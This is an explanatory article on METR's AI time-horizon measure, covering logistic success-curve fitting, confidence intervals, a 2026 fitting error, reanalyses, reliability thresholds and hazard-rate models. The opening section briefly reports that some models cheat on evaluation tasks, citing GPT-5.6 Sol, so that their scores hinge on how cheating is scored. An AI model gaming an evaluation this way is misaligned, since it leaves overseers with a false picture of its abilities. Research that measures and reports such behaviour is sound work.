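METR warns against treating its list of time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, it named Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models with no published horizon. The main reason it gives is limited capacity. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and it publishes a horizon only when the model is public and it is confident in its estimate. For open models, METR also has to find a company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of the private tasks.

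The strongest models may have no usable estimate. When a model cheats, its result can depend almost entirely on how METR scores the cheating, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the TH1.1 suite. If models are left out because they are too capable for the suite, a trend line through the rest will probably understate recent growth.

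## Fitting the success curve

METR has to fit a curve to an agent's results before it can read off a time horizon, because the results don't switch neatly from success to failure at a particular task length.

### The formula

The curve that Kwa and colleagues chose gives an agent's predicted success rate as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, and *p*(*t*) is the agent's predicted success rate on tasks of that length. The agent's 50% horizon is *h*, in the same unit as *t*, and *b* is how steeply the curve falls as tasks get longer. The expression exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

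If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the difference between the logarithms is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the predicted success rate is one half. The predicted rate rises towards 1 as tasks get shorter and falls towards 0 as they get longer. This S-shaped curve is a logistic curve.

The formula uses a base-2 logarithm of task length, which counts doublings, so going from 5 to 10 minutes is the same size of step as going from 4 to 8 hours. Plain minutes would be a poor scale because METR's tasks differ so much in length. Ten extra minutes triple the length of a five-minute task but make almost no difference to an eight-hour one. The formula assumes that each doubling makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount, which is only roughly true.

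The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1. If the curve has steepness *b*, each doubling of task length divides these odds by exp(*b*).

### A worked example: GPT-5 in August 2025

GPT-5's two original horizons, 137 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, are enough to work out *b*. At 25 minutes the odds are 4 to 1, so *b* times the number of doublings between 25 and 137 minutes must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Since 137 is 5.48 times 25, there are 2.454 doublings between them, and

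*b* = 1.386 / 2.454 ≈ 0.56.

Each time task length doubles, GPT-5's odds of success are therefore divided by about 1.76. The predicted success rate is 66 percent for a one-hour task, which is 1.19 doublings shorter than the horizon, and 26 percent for an eight-hour task, which is 1.81 doublings longer.

| Human time | Distance from the 50% horizon | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
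| 1 minute | 7.10 doublings shorter | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 2.45 doublings shorter | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1.19 doublings shorter | 1.96 to 1 | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | none | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1.81 doublings longer | 0.36 to 1 | 26% |
| 24 hours | 3.39 doublings longer | 0.15 to 1 | 13% |

Turning the formula around gives the horizon at any reliability threshold *p*:

*h* × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^(0.693/*b*),

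where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. For GPT-5 at 80 percent, this is 137 minutes multiplied by one quarter to the power 1.23, or 25 minutes again. One can put 99 percent into the formula too, although METR has too few tasks to support the answer. Two agents with the same *b* always have the same ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons, however far apart the horizons themselves are.

### Choosing *h* and *b*

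METR fits *h* and *b* by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the agent's actual results most probable. Any candidate curve gives each run a probability of success. If that probability is 80 percent, a success adds the logarithm of 0.8 (−0.22) to the curve's total, and a failure adds the logarithm of 0.2 (−1.61). METR's program picks the curve with the highest total. It fits each agent separately, so a new model's results never change an older model's horizon.

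METR counts each run as a success or failure when fitting the curve, but Kwa and colleagues also tried using the partial scores that some tasks give. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon to nearly two hours, about twice the usual figure. They thought this estimate was too generous, because on most tasks it is easier to get an average score of 50% than to match a person half of the time.

Some tasks are near-copies of each other. METR's collection contains several crossword tasks that differ in grid size, for example, and an agent that can build one crossword can probably build another. METR sorts the 228 tasks of TH1.1 into about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks and gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of 16 then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It would count as much as 16 without weights, and as much as one if all families counted equally. The square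 root is a rule of thumb between these extremes. Dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10 percent.

### The confidence interval

A different set of tasks would have given a different horizon. METR estimates how different with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates new sets of tasks by drawing at random from the existing one:

1. From its list of task families, METR draws as many families as the list contains, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families turn up two or three times, and others not at all.
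2. Within each of these families it draws tasks in the same way, and within each task it draws runs.
3. It recalculates the weights, fits the curve again and notes the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons as the confidence interval. They drew whole task families first because models tend to succeed or fail on related tasks together. Drawing only individual runs would have made the interval far too narrow.

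For GPT-5 in August 2025, the interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes, a factor of two in either direction. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the same model on TH1.1 and got 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480. The new estimate is 55 percent higher than the old one, so the worked example above is out of date, but the new estimate does lie inside the old interval. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in TH1.1 come from TH1.0.

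The bootstrap doesn't cover every source of error. It treats the human times as exact, though ErnestScribbler found that this barely changes the width of the intervals. It also assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape. Two models can be distinguishable even if their intervals overlap, because an unlucky draw of tasks affects both alike. One of the method's main authors wrote for METR in January 2026 that many people overstate how precise the horizons are. Given intervals this wide, "2 hours 17 minutes" would be better read as "somewhere between one hour and five".

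### The mistake of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program differed slightly from METR's description of it. The program subtracted a penalty from each curve's total that grew with the square of the steepness. This technique, called regularization, is commonly used to keep a statistical model from fitting noise by taking extreme values. Here it pulled the steepness towards zero without good reason, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow.

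A shallower curve can make the 50% horizon too long or too short, depending on where most of the data lie. Nearly all of METR's tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and the model's high success rates on them fix the left part of the curve. A curve that falls more gently from there reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon comes out too long. For a weak model, failures on long tasks fix the right part of the curve, and a gentler slope moves the 50% point toward shorter tasks. The 80% horizons were generally too short for both strong and weak models.

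The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent. In February, METR had estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then its best performer, at 14 hours 30 minutes. The correction lowered that estimate by 17 percent, to 11 hours 59 minutes, but raised the model's 80% horizon slightly, from 1 hour 3 minutes to around 1 hour 10 minutes.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and found that it hardly affected the trend. The best model at that time had a horizon of less than two hours, and the suite contained plenty of longer tasks to constrain the right-hand side of its curve. A year later, the suite had few tasks that Opus 4.6 could be expected to fail, and the choice of penalty strength changed its estimated horizon by two and a half hours.

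### When failing easy tasks lengthens the horizon

The logistic shape causes another distortion, which remains after the correction. The predicted chance of success approaches 100 percent very quickly as tasks get shorter, but agents occasionally fail trivial tasks. If a curve gives a run a 99.9 percent chance of success and the run fails, the failure adds −6.9 to the total log-likelihood, as much as ten failures at even odds. The best fit is therefore a shallower curve that assigns such failures a higher probability, and for a strong model, a shallower curve gives a longer 50% horizon.

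METR showed how large this effect can be by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. But the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

METR then tried other curves. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5 percent, to allow for slips on easy tasks. Others declined more gradually on short tasks, came from survival analysis, or followed the data without a fixed formula. Perhaps the simplest alternative kept the logistic curve but gave all models the same steepness. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of the alternatives shortened recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35 percent, and lengthened their 80% horizons.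 The new estimates generally stayed within the published confidence intervals, partly because those intervals are wide.

To choose between the curves, METR left out one family of tasks, fitted each curve to the rest, predicted the agent's success on the missing family, and repeated this for every family. The logistic curve with a shared steepness did best on both of METR's measures of error. Apparently, estimating a separate steepness for each model adds more noise than information. If so, many of the differences between models in the ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon are probably noise.

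With a shared steepness, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. When METR also tried to correct for random errors in the human times, the methods came much closer together:

| Curve | Opus 4.6, 50% horizon after correcting for noisy human times | Change due to the correction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard logistic curve | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Logistic with a 99.5 percent cap | 7 h 4 min | −37% |
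| Logistic with shared steepness | 7 h 51 min | −6% |
| Survival curve | 6 h 49 min | −39% |

The correction is very uncertain, but on the fitting alone, seven or eight hours looks better supported than twelve. Correcting for METR's omission of failed human attempts would raise the estimate.

### Letting the difficulty curve bend

All the logistic versions assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian dropped this assumption in a reanalysis of METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They started from the logistic curve with shared steepness, which beat METR's standard fit on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

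Their first model replaces log₂ *t* in the formula with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. The spline can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others, but it can never fall, so a longer task never counts as easier. All 26 AI systems share the same spline. METR had earlier tried fitting a separate spline to each system, but this didn't improve the predictions, probably because one system's results are too few to determine the shape.

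The second model uses item-response theory, which test designers developed to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. METR's method is a simplified relative of it, in which human time alone determines how difficult a task is. Nguyen and Fithian instead gave each task its own difficulty, θ, and each AI system an ability, *a*, and set

log-odds of success = *a* − *b*θ.

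A task's difficulty θ is the sum of the spline's value at its human completion time, a deviation for its task family, and a deviation for the task itself. With these deviations, the model can assign a high difficulty to a task that takes people only ten minutes but that every system fails.

The second model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of one task to end the same way. If runs were independent, as the simple logistic model assumes, an agent would either succeed in every run or fail in every run on about 60 percent of tasks. The actual figure is 83 percent. Six or eight runs of the same task therefore provide much less information than the same number of runs on different tasks.

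Nguyen and Fithian tested both models by dividing the task families into five groups, fitting to four groups and predicting the fifth. Two of their four scores assess the predicted probabilities. These are the logarithmic score from maximum likelihood and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The other two assess the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by counting failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. They calculated each score three ways, with equal weights for tasks, equal weights for families, and METR's square-root weights. Both models had better average scores than the starting point on all 12 resulting measures.

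Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the GPT-4 generation of models. For most individual systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest ones the old and new curves are nearly identical. The reanalysis is therefore a good reason to revise the middle of METR's chart, but it changes little for the strongest systems.

### Unequal tenfold steps

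The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of its length, as METR's formula assumes, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects horizons. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.56, as for GPT-5, except that the whole range from 3 to 30 minutes counts as only half a doubling. An AI system with a three-minute horizon then completes 43 percent of 30-minute tasks, so it needs to gain only 7 percentage points on them to reach a 30-minute horizon. The next tenfold increase, to five hours, is 3.3 full doublings. A system with a 30-minute horizon completes only 13 percent of five-hour tasks and needs to gain 37 points. In log-odds, the second increase requires nearly seven times as much improvement as the first.

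For the same reason, horizons inside the flat stretch are hard to estimate precisely. Slightly better or worse results can move the 50 percent point by many minutes. Some of the new estimates for models in this range fall outside METR's 95 percent intervals, which assume that the logistic shape is correct.

When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their second model to minutes, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and much more closely than their own new horizons did. A straight-line fit uses an agent's results on tasks of every length, so a flat stretch in the middle has limited influence on the agent's estimated position. METR's published figures therefore work well as a scale of ability, even where they are inaccurate in minutes. Equal steps on that scale are roughly equal improvements, whereas a small improvement can move the literal horizon from 3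 to 30 minutes. The reanalysis also does not challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart, because release dates are not used to fit the curves.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend a second chart, shown next to the horizons, that plots each system's predicted success rate on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the system's release date. The lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, which shows that a model whose horizon rose from 4 to 15 minutes had not improved very much.

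## What 50, 80 and 99 percent reliability mean

METR can read a horizon off the success curve at any reliability threshold, and the result depends heavily on the threshold. On GPT-5's original curve, the horizon is 137 minutes at 50 percent reliability and about half a minute at 99 percent. Epoch AI cited required reliability as one reason an AI system with an hour-long horizon may not have automated every shorter task.

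### Why 50 percent is the standard

The 50 percent threshold is mainly a statistical choice. An agent's success rate changes fastest with task length near 50 percent, so the data determine that horizon most precisely. For GPT-5, an error of one percentage point in the measured success rate moves the 50 percent horizon by about 5 percent. Near 99 percent, the success rate barely changes with task length, so mistaking a 98 percent success rate for 99 percent would change the horizon by a factor of 2.4.

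Kwa and colleagues point out that measuring a horizon at any success rate requires many tasks that are about as long as the horizon and that the agent completes at about that rate. They added the 80% horizon to check that the trend didn't depend on the choice of 50%. METR warns that the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent estimate, because the fitted curve has only two parameters and cannot fit the top and bottom of the data separately. Better results on very long tasks can therefore shorten an agent's 80% horizon.

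In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that 50 percent is an arbitrary and low bar, and that a chart based on it does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. Calling the threshold arbitrary goes too far, because 50 percent is the easiest level to measure statistically, but he is right that the easiest level to measure may not be one that matters to a user.

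### Stricter thresholds for GPT-5

METR published only the 50% and 80% horizons below. The other three are extrapolations from them, using the formula for the success curve.

| Reliability threshold | GPT-5's horizon | How much shorter than the 50% horizon | Effect if 2 percent of tasks were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | – | 5% shorter |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 5.5 times | 12% shorter |
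| 90% (extrapolated) | about 9 minutes | 15 times | 24% shorter |
| 95% (extrapolated) | 3.7 minutes | 37 times | 47% shorter |
| 99% (extrapolated) | half a minute | 280 times | no horizon at all |

The extrapolated figures depend on the assumed shape of the curve. If the hazard rate (the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task) were constant, as in the model that Ord considered in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply a 99% horizon of about two minutes, four times the figure in the table. The 90% and 95% horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so a slightly different success rate could move these horizons by many minutes. The 95% and 99% horizons also fall in the gap between SWAA and HCAST, where METR has few tasks.

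The last column shows why faulty tasks are such a problem at high thresholds. If 2 percent of the tasks at every length were broken and impossible to pass, no agent could score above 98 percent. This would barely affect the 50 percent horizon, but METR notes that every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero, however good the model was.

METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty or wrongly scored. TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths. Even with 300 tasks, an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time would fail only about three, and chance could easily make that one or five. If the tasks were too similar, they might also miss the kind of problem that would make the agent fail in actual use. The tasks would also have to be very short, which METR says makes them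 harder to design and reliable human times harder to get.

METR expects horizons at higher thresholds to follow a similar trend. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled about as fast, every 204 days compared with 207. Marcus replies that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether horizons at those thresholds will keep rising.

Although the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, their matching doubling times are evidence that models made fewer mistakes on short tasks as they learned to do longer ones between 2019 and early 2025. If models had kept making mistakes just as often on short tasks, their curves would have become flatter and their 80% horizons would have grown more slowly. It seems reasonable to expect a similar trend at 90%, but at 99% rare mistakes on trivial tasks would matter most, and METR's data provide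 little evidence of how quickly those are disappearing. If the trends do stay parallel, a stricter threshold delays a forecast by a fixed amount of time.

### Two ways to succeed half the time

A 50 percent success rate could mean that an agent always completes half of the tasks and never completes the other half, or that it has an even chance on every task. METR found a mixture of the two in GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around the model's 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

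METR usually runs each task six times, so an agent that succeeds in every run could still fail on another attempt. An agent with a 90 percent chance of completing a task has a 53 percent chance of succeeding six times in a row.

How much retries help depends on how an agent's successes are distributed across tasks. The table compares three agents that each succeed in half of their attempts. The figures for the agent with METR's split are based on an assumed 50 percent chance of success in each attempt at a mixed task.

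| Agent | One attempt succeeds | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has an even chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| METR's split for GPT-5 | 50% | 66% | 34% |

If someone can recognize a correct result, for example by running a program's tests, they can run the agent five times and keep a success. The relevant column is "at least one of five succeeds". The agent with an even chance on every task would almost always succeed at least once. With METR's split, the retries raise the success rate by 16 percentage points, and even unlimited retries could not raise it above 67 percent, because the agent cannot do a third of the tasks.

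If there is no way to recognize a correct result, running the agent five times and picking one answer leaves the success rate at 50 percent in all three cases. A majority vote can help if the answers are easy to compare, but only on tasks where the agent is usually right. With three attempts, voting raises a 70 percent success rate to 78 percent, leaves a 50 percent rate unchanged, and lowers a 30 percent rate to 22 percent.

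### A typical task or a random one

Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also affect what an 80 percent horizon means. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates an agent's chance on a task of average difficulty for its length from its average chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. The two are equal at 50 percent, because easy tasks raise the average as much as hard tasks lower it, but at 80 percent the average is lower. For example, an agent might have odds of 4 to 1 (80 percent) on one task, odds 16 times better (98 percent) on a second and odds 16 times worse (20 percent) on a third, all of the same length. Its average success rate is only 66 percent, because its chance on the easy task can't rise far above 80 percent.

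The reanalysis found that 80% horizons under the two definitions differ by a factor of about ten or more. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reanalysis gave 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and less than one minute for a randomly chosen task. Its author argued that the shorter figure is the one that matters in practice, and that METR's 80% horizons were therefore far too long.

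Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's curve is already closer to the random-task definition, because METR fits it to all tasks of a given length, both easy and hard. The author accepted that METR had not computed the horizon for a task of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the random-task definition is right, but his statistical model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models.

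The two analyses probably disagree because they treat tasks with estimated human times differently. The reanalysis counted errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which makes tasks of the same length look more varied than they are. The statistician measured the variation only on tasks that people had completed. That seems like the better choice, and METR's own tests of other curves also mostly lengthened the 80% horizons, so the claim that those horizons are ten times too long is probably wrong. But two careful models differ by a factor of about 20, which is a good reason not to take any 80% horizon literally.

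### Consistency over repeated runs

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) studied reliability separately from the average success rate. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times and turned off deliberate randomness in the models' outputs where they could.

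Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. METR's split for GPT-5 would score about 0.67. (With only five runs, an agent that tossed a coin on every task would score 0.2 on average, not 0, because five tosses never split evenly.)

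Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency across all models, including the newest. Agents often failed when they retried a task they had already solved. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded instructions without changing their meaning, although most coped well with simulated technical faults such as failed connections. An overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to such changes and how well agents predict their own success. Over 24 months, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

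This is compatible with the rapid growth in 80% horizons because the two results measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that fails every task gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. That may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. Their overall score also rewards taking similar steps and using similar amounts of computing in each run, which matters for auditing and budgeting but not for whether the work gets done.

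METR's curves can improve without any change in this kind of consistency. If GPT-5's horizon grew eightfold and its curve kept the same steepness, its success rate on one-hour tasks would rise from 66 to 91 percent. The agent would be as erratic on tasks near its new 18-hour horizon as it was on tasks near the old one. Users would therefore see more reliable results on the same work, but might see no improvement if they gave each new model harder work.

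### What a failure costs

The threshold that matters for a particular use depends on how expensive it is to check the work and how much damage an unnoticed mistake would do. Suppose a task costs *w* if a person does it. An agent's attempt costs *a*, checking the result costs *c*, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If a person does the task whenever the check finds a failure, the expected cost is

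*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

Using the agent saves money if *p* is greater than (*a* + *c*)/*w*. If nobody checks, and an unnoticed failure costs *L*, the expected cost is instead

*a* + (1 − *p*)*L*.

Kwa and colleagues valued an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, based on average pay at one level at Google, so a two-hour task costs $287 when a person does it. More than 80 percent of their agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would, so $29 is a fairly cautious estimate for one agent attempt at that task. Maintainers grading solutions to issues in METR's own code took 3.5 minutes on average, or about $8 of an engineer's time, while contractors took 8 minutes.

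| How the agent's work is used | Expected cost at 50% success | At 80% | At 99% | Success rate needed to beat $287 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking takes 3.5 minutes | $181 | $95 | $40 | 13% |
| Checking takes an hour | $316 | $230 | $175 | 60% |
| No checking, and a failure costs $10,000 | $5,029 | $2,029 | $129 | 97.4% |

With quick checks, an agent that fails half the time saves over a third of the cost. If checking takes half as long as doing the task, the same agent loses money. Without checks, the required success rate depends mostly on the damage a failure causes. It is 74 percent if a failure costs $1,000 and 99.7 percent if it costs $100,000. This fits METR's view that some tasks need a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish assistants, whose work a person approves, from agents whose output takes effect directly.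 They note that coding assistants became widely used despite imperfect reliability because users catch many of the mistakes.

The same numbers show that retries may be worth little. With METR's split for GPT-5, an agent that has failed a task once has a 17 percent chance of succeeding on a second attempt, because it can probably never do that task. This is just above the 13 percent needed to justify the cost of another attempt and a quick check. After two failures the chance is 10 percent, and it is cheaper to give the task to a person.

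These calculations favor agents in some respects. They assume that the check catches every failure, and the 3.5-minute average comes from a handful of mostly small issues, several of which took a maintainer only 5 minutes to fix. For work that short, checking could use up most of the time saved. METR also argues that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take a person longer.

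If an agent could tell when it had failed, people would spend much less time checking its work, since they could concentrate on the doubtful results. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But a perfectly calibrated agent could say "70 percent" after every task and be right 70 percent of the time, which wouldn't show people which results to check. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it didn't noticeably improve and some of the newest models were worse, so an agent's confidence is still a poor substitute for checking open-ended work.

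### Comparing agents with people

The calculation also assumes that a person never fails. If people made the same $10,000 mistake on 10 percent of tasks, an unchecked agent would need to succeed on only about 87 percent of tasks to be cheaper. One critic of METR's method has argued on similar grounds that fixed thresholds underestimate AI. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so it makes little sense to require a 50 or 80 percent success rate from an AI system on tasks so long that people don't reach that rate themselves.

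METR's baseliners had a 50% horizon of about 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's. Their success curve is flatter, however, with a steepness of about 0.385, compared with 0.58 in METR's fit for GPT-5 (the two published horizons imply a slightly lower 0.56). It gives them a 22 percent chance on 16-hour tasks and, if extended that far, about 7 percent on tasks that take a working month. The critic proposed defining an agent's horizon as the task length at which its curve crosses the human one. If the agent has a 50% horizon of *h* and steepness *b*, and people have *h*′ and *b*′, the curves cross at the length *t* given by

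log₂ *t* = (*b* log₂ *h* − *b*′ log₂ *h*′) / (*b* − *b*′).

GPT-5 and the human baseliners are equally reliable on tasks of about four and a half hours, where both succeed about 36 percent of the time. GPT-5 is more reliable than the baseliners on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. Horizons defined as the task length at which the two success rates are equal doubled every 1.9 months, far faster than METR's.

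The next results showed how unstable the measure is. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released a few days later, had one of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. METR's estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. The steepness of Opus 4.5's curve was about 0.40, so close to the human figure that the formula divides by almost zero. Where the two curves cross, both predict a success rate of about four or five in a million. With a steepness of 0.45 and the same 50% horizon, the result would have been a few hundred thousand minutes at most.

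The critic read the 444 billion figure as a sign that Opus 4.5 had caught up with METR's baseliners on the tasks in the suite, and did not take it literally either. The measure also depends heavily on the baseliners' success rate. If people could complete half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 would be 36 minutes, slightly below the 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Kwa and colleagues think the way METR paid the baseliners made their success rate artificially low.

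Another reply was that Opus 4.5's curve might be flat because of unexpected failures on fairly easy tasks. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a flatter curve moves the crossing point further out, so an agent could get a much longer horizon by doing worse on short tasks.

The critic's basic point still seems right. Someone deciding whether to replace a person with an agent should compare the failure rates of the two, and a fixed threshold doesn't do that. METR's data aren't good enough for this comparison. Better data would require people with a stronger reason to finish the tasks and, as David Rein told AXRP, more people attempting each one.

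## Why success falls as tasks get longer

The logistic formula describes how an agent's success rate falls with task length but doesn't explain why. A person who can do one day's work can usually do a second, so it isn't obvious why an agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks should fail most 16-hour ones. In 2025, Toby Ord proposed that agents make fatal mistakes at a steady rate, and that longer tasks give them more opportunities to make one.

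### A constant hazard rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord assumed that the hazard rate stays the same throughout a task, measured per minute of human time. An agent with a 50% horizon of *h* has an even chance of getting through a stretch of length *h*, then an even chance of getting through the next one. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is therefore

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

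Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so *h* is the agent's half-life. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*h* × log₂(1/*p*).

The 80% horizon is then 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. Ord calculated that with a seven-month doubling time, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

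The hazard rate would be constant if tasks were long chains of subtasks, each with the same independent chance of failure, and a single failure ruined the whole task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a small gain in per-step accuracy can then greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, while one that gets 99.9 percent right has an even chance of completing 693. The horizon becomes ten times longer, even though the improvement would hardly show on a test of single steps.

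A constant hazard rate implies that a model's 80% horizon is 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, with its original 50% horizon of 137 minutes, this predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR reported 25. The 95 percent interval that tdko quoted for the 80% horizon runs from 8 to 65 minutes, so the gap doesn't refute the hypothesis. But the prediction is also too high for other models, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons.

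METR's human baseliners depart from the formula much more clearly. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would give them about a 6 percent chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

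### A falling hazard rate

The usual next step in survival analysis is the Weibull curve,

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*),

where *s* sets the time scale and *k* determines how the hazard rate changes. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data in January 2026 and found *k* below 1 for every model.

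In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate because of this result. He estimated *k* at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. The agents' value had changed little as models improved, so the way their hazard rates changed during a task had not become more like people's. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard rates were lower throughout a task.

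If an agent and a person both have a 50% horizon of two hours, the gap in *k* means that the agent does better on short tasks and worse on long ones. With *k* at 0.6, the agent succeeds on 82% of 15-minute tasks and 9% of 16-hour tasks. With *k* at 0.37, the person succeeds on 73% of the 15-minute tasks and 22% of the 16-hour tasks.

GPT-5's two published horizons imply a *k* of about 0.67. Its hazard rate would then fall by about a fifth each time it got twice as far into a task. The fit is exact, but a curve with two adjustable numbers can always match two horizons, and the logistic curve matches them too. The curves differ elsewhere:

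| Curve for GPT-5 | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 1-hour tasks | On 8-hour tasks | On 24-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 44 min | 2 min | 74% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| Logistic | 25 min | 30 s | 66% | 26% | 13% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.67 | 25 min | 14 s | 67% | 20% | 4% |

METR's data aren't enough to show which curve is right for very short or very long tasks. According to Ord, the logistic curve fits slightly better overall, but he slightly favored the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data. His 99% horizon for the Weibull was a twentieth of the logistic one, while the two differ only by a factor of two in the table. The table's gap is probably smaller because both curves had to pass through the same two horizons. Ord called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

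### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A falling hazard rate may mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, but it can also result from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if no agent improves in this way. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard rate is constant within each task, but the overall rate falls because agents tend to fail the hard tasks earlier, so the tasks still running are increasingly the easy ones.

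| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Prediction from one constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 25% | 59% | 59% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 6% | 47% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 0.4% | 38% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 57% | almost 0 | 29% | 1.5% |

The last column starts from the average success rate at one hour and squares it each time task length doubles. The actual average falls far more slowly than that. By four hours the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so making tasks longer mainly reduces its success on the easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer.

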